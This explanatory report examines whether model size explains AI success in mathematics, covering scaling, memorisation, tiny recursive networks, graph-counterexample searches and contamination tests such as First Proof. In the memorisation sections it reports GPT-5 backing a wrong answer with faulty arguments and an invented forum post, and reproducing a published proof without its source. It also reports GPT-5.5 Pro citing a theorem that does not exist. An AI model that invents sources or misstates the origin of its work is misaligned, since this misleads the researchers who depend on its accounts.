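Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that exponents this small make further growth a very poor investment. A tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by only 16 per cent. But a millionfold increase makes a large difference. The formula gives a loss of about 3.9 for a million parameters and 1.4 for a trillion, although a trillion is far beyond the sizes OpenAI used to fit the law. At the higher loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 2 per cent, and at the lower loss about 25 per cent. These figures make it likely that size matters a great deal over this range, but they don't show what it does for mathematics, because Coveney and Succi also warn that loss is a poor guide to the quality of a model's answers.

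### What a million parameters can store

Parameters certainly provide storage. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much by training transformers on random sequences. Random data contains no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 1.06 million parameters could hold about 3.75 million bits, or 470 kilobytes. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised this only to about 500 kilobytes.

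Estimates of how much a model can store per parameter depend on the experimental set-up. Li cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, from experiments with invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.8 bits for random labels. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters can store 250 to 450 kilobytes, and one with a trillion can store 250 to 450 gigabytes.

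The unit distance proof used research-level number theory. A single 500-page textbook is more than a megabyte of plain text, and even after ordinary compression it would fill most of the space in a million-parameter model. The model would also need to store English. Since nobody knew beforehand which parts of mathematics the proof would need, the model would have to store far more than the proof used.

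The Jacobian conjecture requires less stored knowledge than the unit distance problem, because the rules of algebra and calculus behind van den Essen's derivation take up very little space. Lack of storage is therefore a strong reason to expect a million-parameter model to fail at the unit distance problem, but a weak reason to expect it to fail at the Jacobian conjecture. The main obstacles to solving the latter would be choosing the right form for the map and doing the algebra without mistakes.

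So far, better training has not raised the limit on how much a model can store. Across 100 open models with known release dates, Li found that recall of obscure facts at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reasoning scores at a given size have risen much faster.

Software can get round the limit by letting a model look things up, though a million-parameter model would still have to understand what it found. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored 34.85 on Zhang's exam without tools. With code and web access it scored 119.35, more than any of the nine models scored without tools, though running code probably accounts for much of the gain.

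### Reliability over many steps

Larger size could also help by making each step more reliable, since small errors compound over a long argument. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this effect separately from knowledge and planning. They gave a model a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. The prompt supplied all the necessary knowledge and the plan, so a model could fail only by making mistakes in carrying out the plan.

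The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, at first without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. The larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15. The advantage of size is striking because a larger memory does not help with this task. Combining the outputs of several parallel runs of a smaller model did not reproduce this advantage.

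Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors in later turns, and larger models were no less susceptible. Training a model to reason before answering removed this weakness, and it affected how much a model could do in one turn far more than size did. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, could not manage four additions in one turn without writing out its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a version of the same model trained to reason, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100.

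So increasing the size of models makes them more reliable, at least between 4 and 32 billion parameters, but it is not the only way to do so. The chain of thought behind the unit distance proof ran to hundreds of pages. A model without reasoning training, whatever its size, would be unlikely to get through an argument that long.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...", as quoted in *Emergence* (2025). They collected over 100 examples. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), arithmetic from a few examples appeared at about 13 billion parameters, and useful chain-of-thought reasoning at about 100 billion. Below these sizes, models did little better than chance.

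In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their main finding that all-or-nothing scores jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Suppose that an arithmetic answer has eight digits, and that a model's chance of getting each digit right rises with size from 50 to 70, 90 and 99 per cent. If the digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.4 to 6, 43 and 92 per cent. Marking only whole answers therefore makes gradual improvement look like a sudden new ability.

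A pass mark can also make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score that rises steadily with the logarithm of model size. If the test reports only whether the score exceeds a threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at a single size.

Later work found that scoring does not explain every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a reply by Du and colleagues, who plotted performance against pre-training loss instead of model size. On certain tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a particular value, even under continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. However, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*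 (2025) points out that loss can stop predicting performance when the test differs from the training data.

If the threshold depends on loss rather than size, a smaller model can reach it by training longer on better data, which lowers loss. The size thresholds reported in 2022 have since fallen considerably. Qwen3.5-4B has less than a third of the parameters that Wei and colleagues associated with simple arithmetic, yet it solves about three quarters of the problems in a demanding mathematics tournament.

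The all-or-nothing scoring criticised in tests of models is also how mathematicians judge attempts to settle a conjecture. A disproof with one false lemma does not settle it, and neither does a map whose determinant is only nearly constant. Smooth improvement in a model's reasoning could therefore produce a real and abrupt change in whether it settles open problems. A score of zero on puzzles may also understate how close a small model is to solving them, so anyone who tests one should also record how many of its steps are right.

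### Small models with large teachers

The strongest evidence against crediting model size for high maths scores comes from small models with unusually good training. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) presents VibeThinker-1.5B, from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. The model scored 74.4 on AIME 2025 and 50.4 on HMMT 2025. DeepSeek-R1, which is about 450 times larger and was released ten months earlier, scored 70.0 and 41.7.

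In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a successor twice the size. They had strong models write several solutions to each training problem, discarded any that failed their checks and trained the small model to imitate the rest, a method known as distillation. They then applied reinforcement learning, giving the most weight to problems the model solved about half the time. The next table compares the resulting model with much larger open models.

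| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8 | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 81.8 | 87.6 |

The AIME score is not a lucky run, because Xu and colleagues averaged it over 64 attempts at each problem. Memorisation is harder to rule out completely. They removed training questions that shared sequences of words with the tests, which would not catch a rephrased problem. But in programming contests held in April and May 2026, 123 of the model's 128 first submissions were correct.

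AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and the four models are effectively level. The test may be too easy to separate them. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level problems, the small model is two to six points behind. On GPQA Diamond, which depends much more on knowledge, it is 12 to 17 points behind. Xu and colleagues propose that reasoning can be compressed into few parameters, while broad knowledge cannot. Li's results on factual recall support the claim about knowledge.

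Checking only final answers is a limited test because a disproof may need a long written argument. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write olympiad proofs. They first trained it to imitate 7,500 proofs by a model with 685 billion parameters, then used reinforcement learning, with another language model grading its proofs. The model scored 40 per cent on IMO-ProofBench, and 57 per cent when a program let it repeatedly work, summarise its progress and continue, for up to two million tokens per problem. With this program, it scored higher than GPT-OSS-120B, which is 30 times larger, and close to Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

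These comparisons set a small specialist against large generalists, so they isolate the effect of size no better than the original claim does. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a trillion-parameter model trained with the VibeThinker recipe would probably do better still. The small models also depended on large ones for their training material. The comparisons do show that a trained model can do competition mathematics at a high level with far fewer than a trillion parameters.

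### What parameters alone explain

Comparisons that hold size fixed show how much other factors matter. Qwen3.8-27B scored 38.07 on Zhang's exam, more than twice Qwen3.5-27B's score, although it also used more tokens than any other model with a full count. By Qwen's figures, Qwen3.5-27B scored 24.3 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, while the older and larger Qwen3-235B scored 18.2 per cent. According to Coveney and Succi, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 brought no substantial improvement in mathematics or science, although outsiders guessed that it had 5 to 10 trillion parameters. It relied on pre-training, without the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. This is only one case, and the model's size is a guess, but it fits the difference between DeepSeek-V3 and R1.

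Having more parameters most clearly helps a model store knowledge, and no change in training has yet made up for having too few. It also helps somewhat with reliability and with how much a model learns from the same training, though the evidence covers only models with between about half a billion and 72 billion parameters. For competition mathematics, once a model has a few billion parameters, training and test-time compute seem to matter more than adding parameters.

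A general-purpose model with a million parameters would be too small to store the knowledge behind the unit distance proof. But a 3-billion-parameter model, which is 3,000 times larger, matches a trillion-parameter one on AIME. If the several-hundred-fold difference in size between those two helped to produce the disproofs of 2026, it probably did so more by adding knowledge than by enabling a kind of reasoning that smaller models cannot learn.

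## What small special-purpose networks can do

A general-purpose model with a million parameters would struggle even to read a puzzle, because it has so little room to store English. A network built for one kind of puzzle takes in a grid of symbols and puts out another grid, so it needs no English and can use all of its parameters for solving. Such networks are therefore a better test of whether small size alone explains failure on basic puzzles.

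### A network that revises its answer

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the best-known example, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM has two layers. The version for Sudoku has 5 million parameters, and the version for larger grids has 7 million. Both have several times the million parameters in the claim, but they are about a hundred times smaller than any model in the controlled comparisons of reasoning.

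TRM works with three grids of numbers: the question x, its current answer y, and a scratchpad z whose numbers have no fixed meaning. The same small network, f, updates both the scratchpad and the answer:

z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

TRM runs this cycle three times per step and takes 16 steps, so a single Sudoku passes through the two layers 336 times, equivalent to a network 672 layers deep. The parameter count stays at 5 million because every pass reuses the same parameters. Like a chain of thought, the repeated passes give the model more computation per problem, but TRM doesn't write out its working as text.

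During training, a program compares the answer with the correct solution after every step, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it has reached. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the network on only 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, each in 1,000 reshuffled versions, and tested it on about 423,000 others. A puzzle counted as solved only if every cell was right. The table gives the percentage solved on this test, on 30-by-30 mazes, and on the two older versions of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles.

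| Model | Parameters | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 5 or 7 million | 87.4 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Single-pass network | 27 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini (high) | undisclosed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | not given | not given | 37.0 | 4.9 |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | not given | not given | 66.7 | 16.0 |

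The network in the second row also learned from the small puzzle sets and had over five times as many parameters as the Sudoku version of TRM, but it had to answer in one pass and solved no Sudokus. TRM's own Sudoku score fell from 87.4 to 79.5 per cent when it had four layers instead of two, with fewer repetitions to keep the computation about equal. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes this drop to overfitting, where a network with spare capacity fits the details of its 1,000 training puzzles instead of learning how to solve Sudokus.

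Extra passes, however, help a great deal. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) describes a simplified version with the same number of parameters. Without retraining, its Sudoku score rose from 85.1 per cent with 8 steps to 91.2 with 16 and 96.7 with 64.

Repeated runs help too. TRM normally gives the same answer to a puzzle every time, so *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) added random noise to the scratchpad and ran each puzzle 100 times. On one puzzle that the ordinary TRM had failed, eight of the 100 runs succeeded. The network also estimates whether its answer is correct, and choosing the run with the highest estimate raised the Sudoku score from 87.3 to 98.75 per cent. At least one run was right on 99.06 per cent of the puzzles, so this method almost always selected a correct answer when there was one.

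The published maze score was too low because of a fault in the training data. A maze can have several shortest paths, and the original program labelled rotated and reflected mazes with paths that did not follow the rule used for the test answers. When Glass and colleagues corrected the labels, TRM reached 94.5 per cent.

The language models' scores of zero are less significant than they look. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate TRM network for each benchmark, and trained the Sudoku network only on a million versions of Sudoku puzzles. The language models had to write out a whole grid without an error. A short conventional program can solve any Sudoku by trial and error, so a language model that is allowed to write and run code can easily solve the puzzles that way.

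Sghaier and colleagues more recently compared their 7-million-parameter network with seven language models from early 2026 on 49 pencil puzzles of five types, including Sudoku. The network solved 91.2 per cent. The best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 34.7 per cent from a single prompt, and 55.1 per cent of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the seven. The small network had trained on about 99,000 puzzles of these five types and one other, but nobody outside the companies knows how many the language models had seen. The comparison therefore shows what specialised training can do with few parameters, but is little evidence of how the two kinds of model would compare after the same training.

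### What the ARC-AGI scores measure

Each ARC-AGI task shows two or three pairs of grids that follow an unstated rule, such as "fill every closed shape with red". The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. TRM's scores on these tasks have attracted the most attention and the most criticism. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, gave *Less is More* first prize for papers in 2025.

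TRM trains on all the tasks' example pairs beforehand and learns a list of numbers that identifies each task. It isn't given the pairs again when it answers. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this identifier is the only link between a task's examples and its test grid. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) report that replacing the identifiers with blank or random ones reduced accuracy from 40 per cent to zero.

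The drop to zero is less serious than it sounds, because without the right identifier the network has no information about the rule. A person who had not seen the examples would also fail. The training does not include the answers to the test grids either. TRM's real limitation is that it cannot attempt a new ARC-AGI task without further training, whereas a language model can read the examples and try to answer straight away.

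The identifiers also cast doubt on the parameter count. Jolicoeur-Martineau makes 1,000 altered versions of each task, for instance by rotating the grid or swapping colours, and gives each version its own identifier of 512 learned numbers. For the 960 tasks in the ARC-AGI-1 experiment, that comes to as many as 490 million numbers, about 70 times the 7 million in the network. Each number is used for only one version of one task, unlike an ordinary parameter, but the 7 million figure still leaves out most of what training adjusted. The objection does not apply to Sudoku or mazes, where all the puzzles share one identifier.

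TRM's final answer is the most common one across the 1,000 versions of a task. Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that its accuracy was 29.25 per cent without this vote, and that the repeated passes added little, since accuracy was already 38.25 per cent after the first step and levelled off at 40.5. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, reports matching TRM's score with a small ordinary transformer that also learned an identifier for each puzzle. The repeated passes therefore probably do not explain the ARC-AGI scores, although they matter a great deal for Sudoku.

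TRM no longer outperforms most language models. Glass and colleagues' version scores 50.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report 13.33 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public tasks for a program with no neural network. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning system in the 2026 competition scored 91.25 per cent on the benchmark's private tasks, up from 24.03 per cent a year earlier. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a highly ranked entry that uses a language model with 176 billion parameters to write and test a program for each task, and that scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard. Small networks have improved as well. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch,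 scored 35.69 per cent on the same leaderboard.

Large models now have a clear advantage on ARC-AGI-2. Its puzzles differ from one another far more than Sudokus do, which makes it harder to build a special-purpose network for them.

### Adding and multiplying

Networks can learn arithmetic with far fewer parameters than they need for Sudoku. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents for the smallest transformer that could add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 per cent accuracy on 10,000 sums it had not seen. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smaller network could store the answers to only about 170 of the 10²⁰ possible sums, so it has to calculate its answers.

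Papailiopoulos turned the task into a public challenge, and entrants have since built much smaller networks. Liu (2026), in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, shows that one very small network learned place value in training. It gives the two digits in the same column nearly equal weights, and the weights of successive columns are roughly in the ratio 1:10:100. Liu concedes that the design may be "a bit cheating" because he fitted it so closely to addition.

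Multiplication is harder to learn. In an experiment that the University of Chicago described, extra layers did not help, because the problem is in the training. The last digit of the product of two four-digit numbers depends on only two of the eight input digits, but the thousands digit depends on all eight, through four products of digit pairs and the carry from the lower columns. A network trained to predict one output digit at a time learns the easy digits quickly, but the training gives it little guidance towards the partial products it needs for the middle digits.

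Implicit chain of thought is a training method that supplies this guidance. The network first learns from examples with the intermediate steps written out. The training then removes those steps a few at a time, until the network has to give the answer directly. A small network that fails under standard training succeeds with this method, so it was already large enough for the task. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reports that the successful network has learned to combine the distant digits that each part of the answer requires.

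*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) goes further and argues that the distance between the digits results from writing numbers in a line. If the products of digit pairs are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, as in long multiplication on paper, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can do the multiplication. The person who chooses the grid has already solved part of the problem, because the layout contains much of the method.

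### Refuting conjectures with small networks

Networks of this size have also helped to refute conjectures. In *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks* (2021), the mathematician Adam Zsolt Wagner used them to look for counterexamples about graphs. One conjecture concerned two quantities. The matching number, μ, is the largest number of lines in a graph that have no endpoint in common. The spectral radius, λ, measures how densely the points are connected: it is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which points are joined. The conjecture was that every connected graph with n points, where n is at least 3, satisfies

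λ + μ ≥ √(n − 1) + 1

Wagner's method for graphs with 19 points works as follows.

1. List the 171 possible lines between the 19 points in a fixed order. A graph is then a string of 171 yes-or-no choices.
2. Let the network build a large batch of graphs. For each line in turn, it takes the choices made so far and gives a probability for including the line, and the program draws at random with that probability.
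3. Score every graph by how far λ + μ falls below the right-hand side. A connected graph with a positive score is a counterexample.
4. Keep the graphs with the best scores and discard the rest.
5. Train the network to make the choices that produced the best graphs more likely, and return to step 2.

The network starts with random parameters and no knowledge of mathematics. In Wagner's published code, it has hidden layers of 128, 64 and 4 units, with about 52,000 parameters in total. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) recounts that the network soon learned that graphs resembling trees score best, and from there reached a counterexample. There are about 3 × 10⁵¹ ways to make the 171 choices, but according to *A Systematization of the Wagner Framework* (2024), searches of this kind need to score only hundreds of thousands of graphs, so the training must have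 directed the search very effectively.

A counterexample with 19 points is easy to check by hand. It has two hubs, each joined to eight outer points of its own, and a middle point joined to both hubs. Every line touches a hub, so a set of lines with no shared endpoints can contain at most two, and μ = 2. If each outer point has weight 1, each hub √10 and the middle point 2, the weights of any point's neighbours add up to √10 times its own weight. All the weights are positive, so λ = √10. The left-hand side is about 5.16 and the right-hand side, √18 + 1, is about 5.24, so the conjecture fails. With seven outer points per hub, both sides equal exactly 5. Seven on one hub and eight on the other give a counterexample with 18 points. *A Systematization of the Wagner Framework* also reports a counterexample with 18 points.

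Anyone who thought of joining two stars in this way could have refuted the conjecture with a few lines of algebra. Yet *Reinforcement learning for graph theory, I. Reimplementation of Wagner's approach* (2024) notes that the counterexamples known before Wagner's had more than 600 points. Wagner was therefore not the first to refute this conjecture, though he found counterexamples to several others. The
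 paper also describes another conjecture for which the method found no counterexample but produced graphs that suggested to the researchers what one should look like.

PatternBoost (Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues, 2024) adds an ordinary search program to the loop. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains it with a problem whose answer is known, the maximum number of lines a graph can have if no three points form a triangle. For 20 points the answer is 100, achieved by splitting the points into two groups of ten and joining each point to every point in the other group.

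A simple search that adds lines as long as no triangle appears can easily get stuck. If it happens to join one point to the 19 others, it stops at 19 lines, because any further line would complete a triangle. PatternBoost therefore runs the search from many starting points, keeps the best graphs and trains a transformer on them. The transformer then generates new graphs with similar patterns, the search program repairs and extends those, and the cycle repeats. The transformer's graphs don't have to be correct, as long as the search gets further from them than it did before.

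Charton and colleagues used this method to find a counterexample to a conjecture that had been open for 30 years. On an ordinary cube, one can get from any corner to any other along at most three edges. The conjecture gave the number of edges one can remove from a cube of any dimension without making the longest such trip longer. The published code builds on makemore, a teaching program whose default transformer has about 200,000 parameters, so the transformer that helped settle the conjecture probably had well under a million. The method's results varied considerably from problem to problem.

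### Where the difficulty went

These small networks succeed because much of the problem is solved outside the network. A person decided to describe a graph as a string of yes-or-no choices, picked the number of points and turned the conjecture into a score. Such decisions can make a search much easier. For the Jacobian conjecture, supplying the scaling symmetry is a large part of the discovery.

The score also has to reward partial progress. A graph that nearly violates an inequality is worth keeping because a small change may turn it into a counterexample. The unit distance problem offers no such intermediate improvements, so a loop like Wagner's would have had no partial progress to build on. It would also have had no quick way to score its candidates, because each would have needed a proof about infinitely many sets of points.

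Finally, the candidates have to be quick to score. A computer can score a graph with 19 points in a fraction of a second, far less time than a language model needs for one long attempt at a problem.

Failure on puzzles is therefore weak evidence that the million-parameter model is too small. The failure may come from the training, as it did with multiplication, or from having to answer in a single pass, as with the network that solved no Sudokus. Large models can fail for incidental reasons too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, did badly on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 until OpenAI changed two settings. A small model's failure would be stronger evidence if it persisted across several training methods, with plenty of passes and puzzles.

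A counterexample does not by itself show that a large model was needed to find it. But no network in these experiments chose the representation, wrote the scoring program or decided that the conjecture was worth attacking. Large models can do at least the first two, as Frieder's agents do when they write programs for puzzles they have not seen before. So in the Jacobian case, it matters a great deal who thought of the form of the map. If Alpöge supplied it, an algebra program might have done the rest, but if Claude Fable 5 did, it made the kind of choice that Wagner had to make for his network.

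## Tests for memorisation: new problems and altered problems

If Claude Fable 5 did think of the form of Alpöge's map, the idea may still have come from its training data. People use "memorisation" for three different things, and how much credit the model would deserve depends on which one is meant. In recitation, a model repeats an answer stored in its parameters. In a literature find, the model finds the answer in a paper that the people asking don't know about. In recombination, the model uses known techniques to build an answer that nobody has published.

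Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a spectrum from reproducing a known solution to combining known results "in ways that can amount to legitimate research-level mathematics". They add that it can be hard to judge where a solution lies on this spectrum, and that a small change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem. Tao's lecture paper *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) lists contamination by earlier literature among the facts that announcements of AI results often omit.

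A model that solves an open conjecture can't have recited a known answer, but it may have recombined existing results. It may also have found a published solution that specialists had overlooked, which can be ruled out only if someone has searched the literature well. Specialists watched the Jacobian conjecture so closely that they are unlikely to have missed a published counterexample. Minor problems get much less attention, and several "open" ones have turned out to have published solutions.

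### Solutions that were already in print

The best-known case began in October 2025, when the mathematician Mark Sellke reported that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced in a post he later deleted that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found papers that already solved them. The Decoder explains that "open" on the website means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

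Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet and repeated them. That is a fair criticism of the announcement, but it understates how difficult the search was. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the searchers' own account, reports that they had asked GPT-5 to look for existing solutions and that some were very hard to find. The answer to Problem 1043 was in a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. For Problem 515, the model found a 1984 paper that proves a more general result in different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem.

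Problem 750 falls between finding an answer in the literature and recombining known results. The problem is to find a certain kind of graph in which every set of m points contains nearly m/2 points with no lines between them. GPT-5 found a paper about a different property, that nearly all of the m points can be split into two groups with no lines inside either group. GPT-5 then deduced that the larger group must contain nearly m/2 points, which partly answers Erdős's question. This deduction is easy, but an ordinary search engine would not have made it.

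The same mistake happened again two months later. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 to prove Problem 333, and on Christmas morning Barreto posted the proof as probably the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem himself in 1977. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) quotes Barreto as writing that he had "fallen for this twice now". *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) mentions Problem 397 among the AI solutions of January 2026, but the problem turned out to be a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

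A memorised proof can also be mistaken for a new one when nobody has asked for a search. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how many parity checks an error-correcting code needs to exclude every clique, a set of points in a graph that are all joined to one another. For a graph with n points, about n randomly chosen checks are enough. GPT-5's first answer was that this was the best possible, supported by faulty arguments and an invented forum post. When challenged, it produced an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are needed. Guruswami and Gopalan then found a construction that needs no more than that.

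They were delighted until they learned that Noga Alon had published the same result nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof of the lower bound. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* concludes that the model appears to have reproduced Alon's proof without identifying its source. GPT-5 could also have derived the proof independently, since the proof rests on a classical theorem. If it was reciting the proof, it did so unreliably, because in other attempts it set the problem up in the same way but drew weaker conclusions. A low success rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the answer was missing from the training data.

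Searching the literature first is a partial safeguard. After the October episode, Bloom, Tao and others began to record on Bloom's website the problems for which GPT-5 and similar models had found no solutions in the literature. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls such a record a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists.

### First Proof

A safer test uses problems whose answers exist but have never been public. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, takes this approach. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of ten problems that had come up in its contributors' own research. For each problem, the contributors had a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online or in any public forum. The contributors agreed not to discuss the problems with an AI system unless its provider kept no data,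 and not to work for AI companies while they were involved.

In April 2026 the contributors tested their problems on versions of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. They discarded two candidates whose answers followed quickly from existing papers. The models solved none of the ten remaining problems. This check helps exclude problems whose answers can be found in the literature, but it also means the final set contains only problems that strong models had already failed once.

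The organisers ran the main test themselves between 28 May and 1 June. Each system had one attempt at each problem, with 24 hours for the whole set and no human input. The systems could download some papers, so they could recombine existing work.

Thirty expert referees graded the solutions, with two or three assigned to each solution. They knew the systems only by random animal names, and gave each solution one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. The first two counted as passes. An error was minor if a referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without a second check. Bad writing or missing citations could not lower a correct proof's rating below "minor revisions".

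| System | Developer | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus University | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro with one prompt | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Technical faults affected two of the scores. Errors in OpenAI's service left ProofCouncil without a solution to the sixth problem, and timeouts appear to have corrupted parts of Momus's run. *ProofCouncil* (2026) notes that on the other nine problems, ProofCouncil passed six and GPT-5.5 Pro on its own passed four.

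Between them, the systems passed seven of the ten problems. The answers were unpublished, so the systems can't have recited them, but recombining published work explains a good deal of their success. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems tended to do best on problems with a structure similar to published results. 王 (2026) reports in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, a Chinese news report on the test, that Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thinks the unsolved problems were further from the existing literature and doubts that they were harder.

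The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether an AI system could solve it. GPT-5.5 Pro solved a lattice problem essentially flawlessly for $11, though it had taken Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy four to five months of serious work. No system came close to solving Larry Guth's problem in metric geometry, which had taken him about two weeks of part-time work. In its attempt, GPT-5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that exactly matched the required result and attributed it to one of Guth's earlier papers, but that paper contains no such theorem.

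The lattice problem is also the best evidence that closeness to the literature does not fully explain the models' success. Greene and McCoy had written beforehand that there was little literature on the subject and that their argument differed greatly from the closest paper. GPT-5.5 Pro still arrived at their general strategy, which it had no way of looking up. On a problem about random processes, ProofCouncil's proof used a different approach from the contributors' and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

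A third batch followed in October 2026, with ten new problems and proofs of up to twelve pages. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives the number of problems each system passed:

- ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, passed nine.
- GPT-6 Astra on its own passed seven.
- MerLean, another academic harness built on OpenAI models, passed four.
- Siege, Anthropic's entry, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, passed three.
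- Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, passed none.

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's run cost only $36. The scores of the two batches are not strictly comparable, because the problems and the marking changed. In the second batch, wrong answers lost points, and Siege declined to answer five problems, as *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) records. MerLean's score shows that a harness can also do worse than the model it calls.

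### Changing a known problem

New problems take a lot of work, because somebody has to solve each one and keep it secret. Altering an old problem so that the stored answer no longer fits takes less work. The triangle problem from the account of PatternBoost, where two groups of ten points give the maximum of 100 lines, illustrates three ways to do this.

The simplest change is to the numbers. With 30 points the answer is 225, so this change detects a model that has stored only the answer "100", but not one that has stored the method. A tester can also add an irrelevant clause, such as "seven of the points are red", to catch a model that has learned from school exercises to use every number in a question.

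The most demanding change is to a condition that the standard method depends on. Suppose the graph may contain triangles but no closed loop of four lines. The two-group design no longer works, because any two points from one group form such a loop with any two from the other. A model that matches the question to the nearest familiar one will still split the points into two groups.

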